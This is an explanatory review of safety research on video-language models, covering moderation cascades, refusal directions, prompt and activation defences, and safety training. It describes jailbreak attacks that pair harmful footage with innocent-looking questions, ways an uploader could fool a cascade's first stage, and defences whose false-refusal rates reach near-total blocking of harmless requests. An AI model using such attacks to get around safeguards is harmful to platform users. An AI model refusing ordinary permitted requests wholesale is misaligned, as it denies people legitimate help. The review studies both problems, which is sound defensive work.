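The router removed 97.5% of the traffic. In a live experiment covering 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos, and its precision improved by 19%. The second stage reached an F1 score of 61.3% on the videos the router sent to it, compared with 36.8% for a conventional classifier.

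Wang and colleagues put the cost at 1.5% of the cost of running the large model on every video. That is hard to reconcile with the 97.5%, because even with a free router, the large model would still have to process 2.5% of the videos, which would be 2.5% of the cost if all videos cost the same. The videos passed on may have been cheaper than average, or the two figures may come from different measurements. For the platform with 100 million uploads, sending 2.5% of them to Hydrogen would cost about $37,000 a day, plus the cost of the router, instead of $1.5 million.

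### Models and human moderators

A platform can also use people as the second stage. Levi and colleagues, who work at the advertising technology company Zefr, compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The models and reviewers looked for content that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and material for children. They judged at most the first 60 seconds of each video.

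| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Human review cost about 65 cents per video, 17 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 35 times as much as Flash-Lite. The accuracy comparison favours the human reviewers because the labels treated as correct came from the same team. A senior colleague checked only a sample of their work, so if a reviewer mislabelled a video outside that sample, any model that labelled it correctly would be marked wrong.

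The models could have been even cheaper. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite used 792 million video tokens, about 34 times what 1,500 one-minute videos need at 258 tokens per second, apparently because Levi and colleagues sent each video again for every yes-or-no question. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones have probably narrowed the accuracy gap.

Some mistakes came from misleading words. Two models linked a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer" to drugs, and all six did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The models were generally worse in languages other than English.

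Gemini 2.0 Flash found as many of the risky videos as people did, so it could screen videos before human review. Given its precision and recall in each category, it would send about 64% of this set to reviewers, and the total cost would be about $680 instead of $974. The saving is modest because more than half the videos were risky. If only 1% were risky and the model made errors at the same rates, it would send about 23% to reviewers, and the cost would fall to about $285.

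### Confident errors at the first stage

A cascade's second stage can correct only the videos it receives. If the first stage passes on a share s₁ of harmful videos, and the second detects a share s₂ of those, the whole system detects

s = s₁s₂.

If the first stage of a two-stage scanner flags 95% of harmful videos and the second stage confirms 90% of those, the scanner detects 85.5% of harmful videos overall. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%, because the second stage checks only the videos that the first stage flags. On a platform with 100,000 harmful uploads a day, the first stage alone would miss 5,000.

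Wang and colleagues tested their large model only on videos the router had forwarded to it, so its F1 score does not account for violations the router missed. They acknowledge that the router can miss violations. It could miss new kinds of harm in particular, because they may not resemble any example in the bank.

SafeLens sends a video to its second stage only when the probe is unsure, so the second stage cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. At the threshold of 0.9, the probe was wrong on 5.1% of the validation videos it decided, or 3.4% of the whole set. At 0.6, its errors would affect about 12% of the set. These figures include harmful videos that the probe put in the wrong harmful category as well as harmful videos it called safe.

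The probe's confidence may also be less reliable on unfamiliar footage. Its average accuracy fell from 82% on the validation set, which contains real videos, to 73.1% on the AI-generated clips, but the share of clips it passed along rose only slightly, from 33% to about 34%. Either it made more mistakes when it was confident, or the clips it passed along were harder. Nahin and colleagues did not report the accuracy of its confident answers on the AI-generated clips.

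Sending more videos to the slow stage might not help, because that stage relies on the probe. Without captions or the probe's probabilities, the slow stage was 69.7% accurate. Captions raised this to 71.3%, the probabilities to 75.4%, and both together to 76.7%. In one example, the slow stage classified a video of a phone screen as safe until it received the probe's probabilities, then correctly classified it as misinformation. The probabilities could also lead it to repeat the probe's mistakes. Both stages use the same Qwen model, so a perturbation that fools one may also fool the other.

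An uploader who knows about the cascade only has to fool the stage that uses less compute. For SafeLens, the uploader would have to find a perturbation that makes the probe at least 90% confident that a harmful video is safe.

An operator can measure these errors by sending a random share h of the remaining videos to the second stage. The average cost becomes

E[cost] = c₁ + [q + h(1 − q)]c₂.

If a router sends 2.5% of 100 million videos to the second stage, that stage checks 2.5 million videos. Checking a random sample of 1% of the rest adds 975,000, an increase of 39%. If the router had missed 5,000 harmful videos, the sample would contain about 50 of them, which is enough for a rough estimate of how many it misses, provided the second stage detects them.

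## Why a model can recognise harm in a video and still comply

A video-language model can describe a harmful scene correctly and still give a harmful answer about it. In tests on harmful videos, models do this more often when the question sounds innocent than when it is openly harmful. One explanation is that they recognise the harm but do not connect it with refusing. If so, the model already has the information it needs to refuse, and an operator may be able to fix the problem without retraining it.

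### One video, two questions

Video-SafetyBench, the test set from Liu and colleagues, isolates the effect of wording by pairing each of its 1,132 synthetic videos with two questions, one openly harmful and one innocent-looking. This makes 2,264 video-question pairs in 48 categories. Language models wrote about 80% of the harmful questions, and the rest came from existing datasets. A language model then produced each innocent-looking version by replacing the harmful words with a reference to the video, as in the earlier example of the explosive device. Human reviewers checked the questions and the finished videos.

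Each answer receives the harm score described earlier, an average of the ratings from 1 to 5 weighted by the judge's probabilities, and counts as harmful if the score is above 2.85. If the judge gives a 30% probability to a rating of 2, 60% to 3 and 10% to 4, the score is 2.8 and the answer counts as harmless. If the judge instead gives 10% to 2, 50% to 3 and 40% to 4, the most likely rating is still 3, but the score is 3.3 and the answer counts as harmful.

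| Model | Attack success, openly harmful question | Attack success, innocent-looking question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 22.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 25.4% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 77.7% | 84.5% |
| Average of 24 models | 39.1% | 67.2% |

All 24 models did worse with the innocent-looking questions. The gap was large in categories where harmful wording usually triggers a refusal, such as violent crime, where average attack success rose from 17.4% to 46.7%. For unqualified legal, medical and financial advice, it rose only from 73.7% to 80.2%, because the models seldom refused even the openly harmful questions.

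### With and without the video

In July 2026, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, looked for the cause in six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 5,020 video samples from Video-SafetyBench and two other collections, with eight evenly spaced frames per clip. They also ran both kinds of question without the video. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or safe. These are the averages across the six models:

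| Input | Harmful answers | Refusals | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, no video | 14.2% | 77.0% | 8.8% |
| Innocent-looking question, no video | 12.4% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| Harmful question with harmful video | 35.8% | 53.0% | 11.1% |
| Innocent-looking question with harmful video | 48.3% | 14.2% | 37.4% |

With the video present, switching to the innocent-looking question cut refusals by 39 percentage points, but harmful answers rose by only 12 points and safe answers by the other 27. The video also lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful questions from 77% to 53%, so innocent wording is only part of the problem.

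Refusals of innocent-looking questions asked without a video need a different explanation. Qwen2-VL refused 91% of these questions, probably because they mentioned a video it had not received.

The average also combines very different results for individual models. The innocent-looking question raised the rate of harmful answers by 27.6 percentage points on MiniCPM-o-4.5 and 25.5 on Qwen2-VL, but by only 2.1 on InternVideo2.5. On MiniCPM-V-4.5 it lowered the rate from 64.2% to 55.2%.

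### How well the models recognised the harm

A model may comply because it fails to recognise the harm, so Zhang and colleagues tested recognition separately. They asked each model whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, whether it contained a weapon, whether people were in physical contact, and how many people were visible. The models' average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.5%. MiniCPM-V had the lowest average; it counted people correctly only 38.9% of the time but averaged 95% on the other three questions.

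These questions are weak evidence of whether a model recognises harm, since it can count the people in a room without realising that they are planning a fraud. A more relevant test asked models about the harmful intent in 300 videos from Video-SafetyBench. Their answers at least partly matched the reference explanation in 89.9% of cases. If those videos are typical, failing to recognise the intent could explain at most about 10 of the 48 percentage points of harmful answers.

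Showing Qwen2.5-VL-72B more of the video did not solve the problem either. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of frames from 1 to 64, its rate of harmful answers to innocent-looking questions rose from 66.9% to 77.2%.

A model may recognise harm when asked about the scene but not take it into account when answering another question. The labelling instructions in *V-DEAL* also told the models that the video came from a harmful-content benchmark. The results therefore show that the models can recognise the harm, but not that they do so while answering an innocent-looking question.

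### The refusal direction

Before a language model writes its answer, it converts the input into lists of numbers called internal states. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a direction in these states that strongly affects refusal in text models. Adding this direction to the states made models refuse harmless instructions.

Zhang and colleagues estimated a similar direction for each model from the average state in cases where it refused and the average in other cases:

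w = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖,

where μ is an average state and the denominator scales w to length 1. The projection of a state onto w measures how far the state lies in the direction of refusal. Suppose states had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for refusals and (1, −1) for other answers. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8). A new state of (2, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, between the refusal average of 4.8 and the other average of −0.2.

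They estimated the directions from text and image tests, using the state at the last text token. They then averaged the scores from the four layers that best separated refusals from other answers. Scores are comparable only within a row:

| Model | Harmful question, no video | Harmful question with harmful video | Innocent question, no video | Innocent question with harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
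| Qwen2-VL | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 30.88 | 27.27 | 18.17 | 20.70 |
| InternVL3.5 | 3.69 | 30.15 | −19.29 | −0.16 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 41.97 | 49.25 | −8.13 | 10.79 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 23.94 | 16.95 | 4.16 | 9.72 |

In all six models, a harmful question on its own scored higher than a harmful video with an innocent-looking question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm in the footage, but that the footage produces too weak a refusal signal.

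### Testing the explanation

The scores do not always match the models' behaviour. Adding the video to a harmful question raised InternVL3.5's score from 3.69 to 30.15, but its refusals fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. In the two Qwen models, adding the harmful video to an innocent-looking question lowered the score. A weak response to visible harm would by itself have raised the score slightly, so something else about the video must have affected it.

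*V-DEAL* has no condition with a harmless video, so its result could come from the presence of any video rather than from harmful footage. With images, even a blank one can change how often a model refuses. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of openly harmful requests without an image and 88% to 99% with one, including when the image was blank. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused less often with a harmful image (76.9%) than without an image (90.7%).

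MiniCPM-V is an exception to the claim that harmful wording protects a model. It refused 73.2% of harmful questions without the video but only 24% with it. Its refusal score also fell, so the result is compatible with a weak link between recognising harm and refusing. However, the weakness also affects harm stated in words.

The direction is an imperfect measure. In Zhang and colleagues' check on separate video answers, it distinguished refusals from other answers with an AUC between 0.853 and 0.965. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had the lowest AUC, 5% of random directions reached about 0.80 or more. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether changing the models' states along the direction changed their refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites several studies in which a direction detected a behaviour well but was poor at controlling it.

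Research on text models provides better evidence that recognition and refusal are separate steps. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP, which then processes each token separately. The models' internal states already distinguished harmful from harmless requests before this training, and the training did not consistently improve the distinction. But in all 18 models, the training made the MLPs push harder towards refusal words when the request was harmful. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of this push before training and 64% afterwards.

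Weng and colleagues also changed the attention outputs in earlier layers, which altered the models' tendency to refuse. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that effect. This is causal evidence for a path from recognition to refusal, but only for text.

If most safety training uses text, it might strengthen this path more for harmful words than for harmful pictures. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) supports this, reporting that the refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B responded most strongly to harmful text and only moderately to harmful images. The explanation is therefore plausible for video, but the *V-DEAL* experiments do not rule out that a model fails to consider the harm at all.

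### A prompt that favours refusal

*V-DEAL* also tests a remedy that needs only a prompt. The prompt printed in the paper instructs the model to look at the video and the question, treat the request as harmful if there is any realistic chance of harm, and refuse when unsure. Zhang and colleagues describe the remedy as making the model summarise the visual evidence before deciding whether to answer, but the printed prompt has no such step. A longer version adds eight examples, each with a video summary and a safe answer, but no instruction for the model to write its own summary.

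On 2,510 pairs of a harmful video and an innocent-looking question, the prompt reduced average attack success to 0.80%, and the version with examples reduced it to 0.09%. On Qwen2-VL and one of the collections, both versions did slightly better than the published results of SEA, a method that retrains the model. Much of the improvement came from refusing far more often. The table compares the shorter prompt with the earlier results on all 5,020 samples:

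| Model | Refusals, before | Refusals, with prompt | Safe answers, before | Safe answers, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.8% | 91.4% | 27.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 19.8% | 36.8% | 37.5% | 62.9% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 19.4% | 99.1% | 44.4% | 0.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.1% | 72.0% | 40.8% | 25.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 19.3% | 92.7% | 32.9% | 7.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 2.9% | 95.7% | 41.9% | 4.3% |
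| Average | 14.2% | 81.3% | 37.4% | 17.9% |

Refusals rose by 67 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by about 48, because roughly 20 points of the increase came from safe answers that turned into refusals. InternVideo2.5 refused all 2,510 requests when given the eight examples. This guarantees an attack success rate of zero but does not show that the model used the visual evidence. Qwen2.5-VL is the encouraging exception, because its harmful answers fell to 0.28% while its safe answers increased.

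The prompt is likely to cause unnecessary refusals because it allows a normal answer only if the request is clearly harmless and unrelated to any dangerous content in the video. A journalist's question about where a filmed attack took place would not meet that condition. All eight examples are also refusals, so none shows the model when to answer.

Milder prompts have been much less effective. Liu and colleagues told three large models to check the text and images and reject dangerous content. This lowered the attack success rate on innocent-looking questions by a relative 3% to 18% only. For InternVL2.5-78B, the rate fell from 68% to 56.3%.

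A separate safety check can work better than a safety prompt. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) describes a defence in which the same model first judges whether a randomly chosen frame is safe. This reduced attack success more than two safety prompts did on three of the four models tested. The result fits the idea that models can recognise harm they would otherwise ignore, although checking only one frame can easily miss the harm.

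### Risk Awareness Injection

*Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places the failure earlier, in the visual tokens. In its image tests, visual tokens from successful attacks were less similar to the model's representations of danger words than tokens from failed attacks were. The method increases that similarity before the language model processes the tokens.

It starts with nine words or labels for kinds of harm, such as "violence", "fraud" and "weapons", and takes the vector that the model already uses for each. It then measures the cosine similarity between every visual token and every danger word, and changes the tokens that score above a threshold τ:

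h′ = h + Σ s_k · u_k / ‖u_k‖, for every k with s_k > τ,

where h is the visual token, u_k the vector for danger word k and s_k their similarity. If τ were 0.05 and a token scored 0.08 for "fraud" and 0.02 for "weapons", the method would add a vector of length 0.08 in the direction of "fraud" and nothing for "weapons". It does this once, at the first layer. In image tests, changing 0.5% to 1% of the tokens was enough, and changing more made the model worse at perceiving ordinary images.

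On Video-SafetyBench, the method reduced the success rate of attacks that use innocent-looking questions from 41% to 0.7% on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and from 7% to 0% on Qwen3-VL-8B. ShiftDC, an earlier method that adjusts internal states, reduced the rates to 6.8% and 3.2%.

Wang and colleagues gave all of the models a strict safety prompt from the start, with instructions to refuse if any part of the image or question related to a list of unsafe categories. That may help explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 33% with innocent-looking questions, compared with 68.7% in Liu and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues also used a different judge. Its guidelines did not cover unqualified professional advice, and the starting rate in that category was zero, compared with 78% in Liu and colleagues' test. The experiment therefore measures what the injection adds to a strict prompt, not its effect alone.

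The average response time rose only from 2.35 to 2.66 seconds, or 13.2%, compared with 54% for ShiftDC. But an operator has to change the visual tokens inside the model. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot do this, but they could use V-DEAL's prompt instead.

### The missing test on harmless videos

Neither study reports how often the defended models refuse harmless requests about harmless videos. Wang and colleagues tested general ability, and scores barely changed. On MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 56.9 to 56.5. But both tests they used consist of ordinary questions about images, which rarely give a model reason to refuse. A harder test would include toy guns, surgery, war documentaries and staged fights. Risk Awareness Injection might cause needless refusals there, because the model may match a kitchen knife to the word "weapons" as closely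 as it matches a murder weapon.

A low attack success rate does not show how often a model refuses harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 text models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). False refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and several models across that range almost never complied with harmful requests.

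Tests for other media already include harmless cases. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) uses images containing either harmful or harmless written instructions, and *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for audio models, combines the two kinds of error in one score:

score = 2 · TRR · (1 − ORR) / (TRR + 1 − ORR),

where TRR is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and ORR the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.92. If it refuses 80% of harmless ones, it scores 0.33, and a model that refuses everything scores zero.

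Even a small increase in false refusals could block more harmless requests than the number of harmful answers V-DEAL's prompt prevents. Suppose 1% of requests pair a harmful video with an innocent-looking question, and the rest are harmless. In 10,000 requests, the prompt would prevent about 48 harmful answers. It would also block 99 more harmless requests if it raised the false refusal rate by one percentage point, or 990 more if it raised the rate by ten points.

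## Safety training for video-language models

Safety training changes a model's weights, while a safety prompt does not. Three methods from 2025 apply it to video. VideoSafety-R1 trains models on labelled footage and written reasoning. SafeVid uses safe answers that a text model wrote from descriptions of the footage, and SEA uses text and computed substitutes for video.

### What text training leaves uncovered

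Models that accept video mostly inherit their safety from the language model inside them. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, attribute this to how hard it is to collect unsafe images and video for training. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, give an example of what text training can miss. Shown a picture of a bomb, a text-trained model may refuse to explain how to rob a bank with "the product in the image" but still explain how to make the product.

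Adding a video also weakens refusals of openly harmful questions, as Zhang and colleagues found on six models. In *From Evaluation to Defense*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on 3,800 pairs of a harmful video and a harmful question, then repeated the test without the videos. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, adding the video lowered the average share of safe answers from 69.5% to 46.6%. The relative drops averaged 34.2%. GPT-4o's share fell from 98.4% to 73%, and VideoLLaMA3-2B's from 89.3% to 18.4%.

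Learning to process video had not generally erased the models' text safety. Without a video, eight of 13 video models gave more safe answers than the language models inside them. The trouble starts when a video is present, and the video need not be harmful, as a second test with safe videos and harmful questions suggests:

| Model | Safe answers, no video | Safe answers, safe video | Safe answers, harmful video |
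|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 89.3% | 21.5% | 18.4% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 88.2% | 34.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.1% | 59.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1% | 66.7% | 57.3% |

The comparison is approximate because the safe videos came with different questions, but in three of the four models, most of the drop appears even with a safe video. Only the figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit Sun and colleagues' conclusion that harmful content is the main threat. The experiment also includes the harmless-video condition missing from V-DEAL, but only for openly harmful questions.

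The number of frames matters little in itself. When Sun and colleagues stretched still images into videos and varied the sample from 1 to 60 frames, the share of safe answers barely changed. With real footage, a higher frame rate lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of safe answers from 73.2% to 47.4%. Extra frames of real footage add new content as well as tokens, so the content is the more likely cause of the drop.

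### How VideoSafety-R1 gets its data

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to condense YouTube's safety policies into 19 kinds of harm and to suggest 30 search phrases for each. They extended the phrases to ten languages and collected about 64,400 videos. After discarding videos in which little changed, such as interviews, they cut the rest into 15-second clips. One of Alibaba's Qwen models described the risks in each clip, and another labelled it harmful or safe. If the commercial service refused to process a clip, they presumed it was harmful and had VideoLLaMA3 describe it. They then joined neighbouring clips with the same label, which left about 77,600 clips, nearly half of them harmful. Qwen models also wrote the questions.

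Human annotators agreed with 94.8% of the video labels in a sample of 1,000 and 97.4% of the question labels in a sample of 10,000. Agreement on video labels was lowest for nudity, at 88%. If the sample is typical, about 2,400 of the 46,000 training examples have the wrong video label.

The test set, VideoSafetyEval, has 11,400 video-question pairs from the same pool, with clips averaging 52 seconds. One third of the pairs combine a harmful video with a harmful question, another third combine a safe video with a harmful question, and the rest have harmless questions about either kind of video.

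Each training example contains a label for the video, a label for the question, some reasoning and an answer. In one example, the video exposes personal information and the question is how to educate the public about data protection. The video is labeled "unsafe" and the question "safe", and the model should answer the question while warning about the footage. Examples like this teach the model not to refuse every question about a harmful video.

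### Alarm tokens and a changing reward

Training starts with two alarm tokens, vectors whose values the model learns. One follows the visual tokens and the other follows the text. A small classifier takes each alarm token's state in the last layer and predicts whether the video or the question is harmful. The combined loss is

L = L_answer + λ₁L_video + λ₂L_text,

where L_answer measures errors in the written answer, and the other two terms measure errors in the harm predictions. Both weights are 0.1, so losses of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3 give a total of 1.2 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 1.3. The result does not depend much on these weights. Across nine combinations, the share of safe answers on harmful pairs stayed between 82.4% and 85.3%, compared with 78.1% without the harm predictions.

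This stage uses 6,000 safety examples and 4,000 ordinary ones. Another 15,000 safety examples teach the model to write labels and reasoning before its answer, and the last 25,000 are for reinforcement learning. In that stage, as in GuardReasoner-Omni's, each of several answers to a prompt earns a reward:

r = r_format + α · ROUGE + r_video + r_text.

The first term rewards the correct format, and the last two reward correct labels for the video and the question. ROUGE measures how many words and phrases the answer shares with a reference answer. Its weight α changes with the labels:

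α = 0.1 + 0.5(1 − C_video · C_text),

where each C is 1 if that label is correct and 0 if not. The weight is therefore 0.1 when both labels are correct and 0.6 otherwise.

Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right format, and that the format and each correct label earn one point. The advantage in the last column is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely:

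| Answer | Correct labels | ROUGE | α | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.02 | 0.87 |
| B | Both | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.08 | 1.02 |
| C | Video only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.12 | −1.40 |
| D | Video only | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.48 | −0.49 |

The reward gives closeness to the reference text little weight when both labels are right, so the model can phrase its answer freely, and more weight when a label is wrong, which pushes the answer towards the reference. The model cannot raise its reward by making a deliberate mistake, because a wrong label loses a full point and the larger weight adds at most half a point.

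### Gains, false refusals and ablations

VideoSafety-R1 made all three of the models it was tried on much safer, but its effect on harmless questions varied:

| Base model | Safe answers on harmful pairs, before | After | False refusals, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-2B | 18.4% | 89.5% | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.0% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3% | 95.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

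Without a video, the original VideoLLaMA3-2B gave 89.3% safe answers and refused 15.7% of harmless questions. The trained model's figures with video are close to these, so training mostly restored the model's text-only behaviour, including its excess caution. Sun and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models avoided this because they had already gone through reinforcement learning, but no experiment isolates that cause.

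They also compared the method with others on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Self-Reminder is a safety prompt, and the next three are training methods developed for images:

| Method | Safe answers on harmful pairs | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| MM-RLHF | 72.5% | 6.6% |
| SPA-VL | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| VideoSafety-R1 | 95.4% | 1.0% |

VLGuard reached its perfect score by refusing nearly everything. Training on SPA-VL's still images raised the share of safe answers on video by almost 30 percentage points with no recorded false refusals, but the answers were less helpful than VideoSafety-R1's.

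The ablations, which add or remove parts of the method, show the share of safe answers on harmful video pairs and on MM-SafetyBench, a set of attacks that use images:

| Training | VideoLLaMA3-2B, video | VideoLLaMA3-2B, images | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, video | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 30.1% | 54.0% | 31.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.0% | 37.0% | 69.1% | 37.0% |
| With alarm tokens | 78.1% | 38.3% | 72.3% | 38.1% |
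| With alarm tokens and harm predictions | 83.1% | 40.3% | 77.9% | 41.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 83.6% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 58.6% |
| Both stages, without the changing weight | 81.5% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 80.6% |

On VideoLLaMA3-2B, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 56 of the 71 points gained on video. It helped little against image attacks, where only reinforcement learning brought large gains. The changing reward weight added 6 to 8 points on video. The ablations did not measure false refusals, so it is unknown which stage made the model overcautious.

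A model can do well on the harmful pairs without recognising anything in the footage, because every question in them is openly harmful. When Sun and colleagues asked the trained models whether videos from the XD-Violence collection showed violent or abnormal events, the two smaller models were right only 61% and 62.3% of the time. Holmes-VAD, a model built to detect such events, scored 85%. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model correctly refused to help automate harassment, but partly because it mistook a person sitting with their head in their hands for someone self-harming.

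A better test of whether the model attends to the picture shows the harmful question at the top of the video, while the user's text only asks the model to answer it. VideoLLaMA3-2B gave safe answers to 10.6% of these requests before training and 95.7% afterwards. The harm is still stated in words, so this result doesn't show how the model would treat an innocent question about a device it has to recognise by sight.

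Translating the questions into nine other languages raised the trained VideoLLaMA3-2B's share of safe answers to between 97% and 99%, but its helpfulness score fell from 4.6 out of 5 to between 2.6 and 3.1. It often refused outright instead of explaining the risk. Writing out the reasoning raised the average response time from 5.1 to 11.8 seconds.

### SafeVid: descriptions as a bridge

*SAFEVID* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses text models, which already reason fairly well about safety, to train video models. A text model writes a safe answer from a detailed description of a video, and the video model learns from that answer and the footage itself.

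The dataset draws on 12,377 videos covering 30 kinds of scene, from forests to laboratories. Three video models described each video, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions, removing repetition and details that seemed invented. Gemini 2.0 Pro then wrote questions meant to draw out unsafe or misleading answers about each scene. LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered each question from the video, and its answer was used as the rejected one. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer from the description, the rejected answer and guidelines that called for explaining risks and suggesting safer alternatives instead of simply refusing. This produced about 350,000 pairs of answers, or 28 per video.

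Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r))]),

where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, and π(y) the probability of writing answer y to the given video and question. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes likelier than it was and the rejected one less likely.

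The two copies are identical at the start, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, and training makes each token of the chosen answer 10% more likely and each token of the rejected one 10% less likely. The bracket becomes 9.5 + 10.5 = 20. With the β of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, the loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.13. Further changes lower the loss only slightly, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

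Their test, SafeVidBench, has 1,380 questions written by models and 1,380 harder versions in which people disguised the harmful aim, for example with euphemisms or a fictional story. None of its videos or questions appear in the training data. GPT-4o judged the answers:

| Model | Safe answers, basic set | Safe answers, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 54.0% | 46.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video with SafeVid | 96.4% | 85.9% |
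| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SafeVid | 95.9% | 89.8% |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video had the largest average gain, 42.39 percentage points on the basic set. A small part of the data produced much of the improvement on that set, but training on the full dataset helped more with the harder questions and image attacks.

The training also helped against attacks it did not cover, though not evenly. On VLBreakBench, a set of attacks that use images, the success rate against LLaVA-NeXT-Video fell from 68% to 16.5% on the basic questions and from 63.8% to 43.6% on the harder ones. On StrongReject, a set of text attacks, the share of safe answers rose from 1% to only 22.7% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 77.3% to 99.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

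Wang and colleagues cite a "helpful rate" as evidence that the models did not become too cautious. They describe it as a measure on harmless requests, but it seems to be the share of safe answers to attacks that were also helpful. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave safe answers to about three of StrongReject's 313 questions, and its helpful rate was 66.67%, or two out of three. Other models' figures follow the same pattern. The trained model's 100% would then cover only 71 answers and provide no evidence about refusals of harmless questions.

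Safety training improved some general abilities and weakened others. On MMBench-Video, LLaVA-NeXT-Video improved at perception, but its reasoning score fell by 13%, from 1.14 to 0.99. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning score fell by 5%. Both models invented fewer details, perhaps because GPT-4 was instructed to stick to the description and admit uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on text descriptions of videos has a limit. If a description omits a brief gesture or the order of two events, GPT-4 will treat the scene as harmless, and the video model may learn to do the same.

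### SEA: computing a stand-in for video

SEA does not need video footage for safety training. Lu and colleagues reason that a training video does not have to look like anything to a person, as long as the model treats it as showing the right scene. They therefore compute an embedding, the set of vectors that a video encoder would normally produce.

The process starts with a harmful text request, such as one about hiring a hacker. GPT-4o-mini picks out the harmful phrase, expands it into a sentence describing a scene, and replaces it in the request with "this activity" or "this product". SEA then takes the embedding of a blank video and adjusts it until the model describes it as showing that scene:

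E = arg min −½ Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, E), for i = 1 and 2,

where x₁ asks what the video shows, y₁ is the desired description, x₂ asks about its style, and y₂ is a randomly chosen style such as "documentary". The model stays frozen while the embedding changes. Training then pairs the finished embedding with the reworded request and a safe answer.

For Qwen2-VL-7B, each embedding took about 20 seconds on one consumer graphics card, so 3,000 would take 17 hours. The search met its target for 93.7% of the embeddings. But when Lu and colleagues reworded the question about the scene, the model gave the intended content only 69.5% of the time. Nearly a third of the embeddings had therefore been fitted partly to the question's exact wording.

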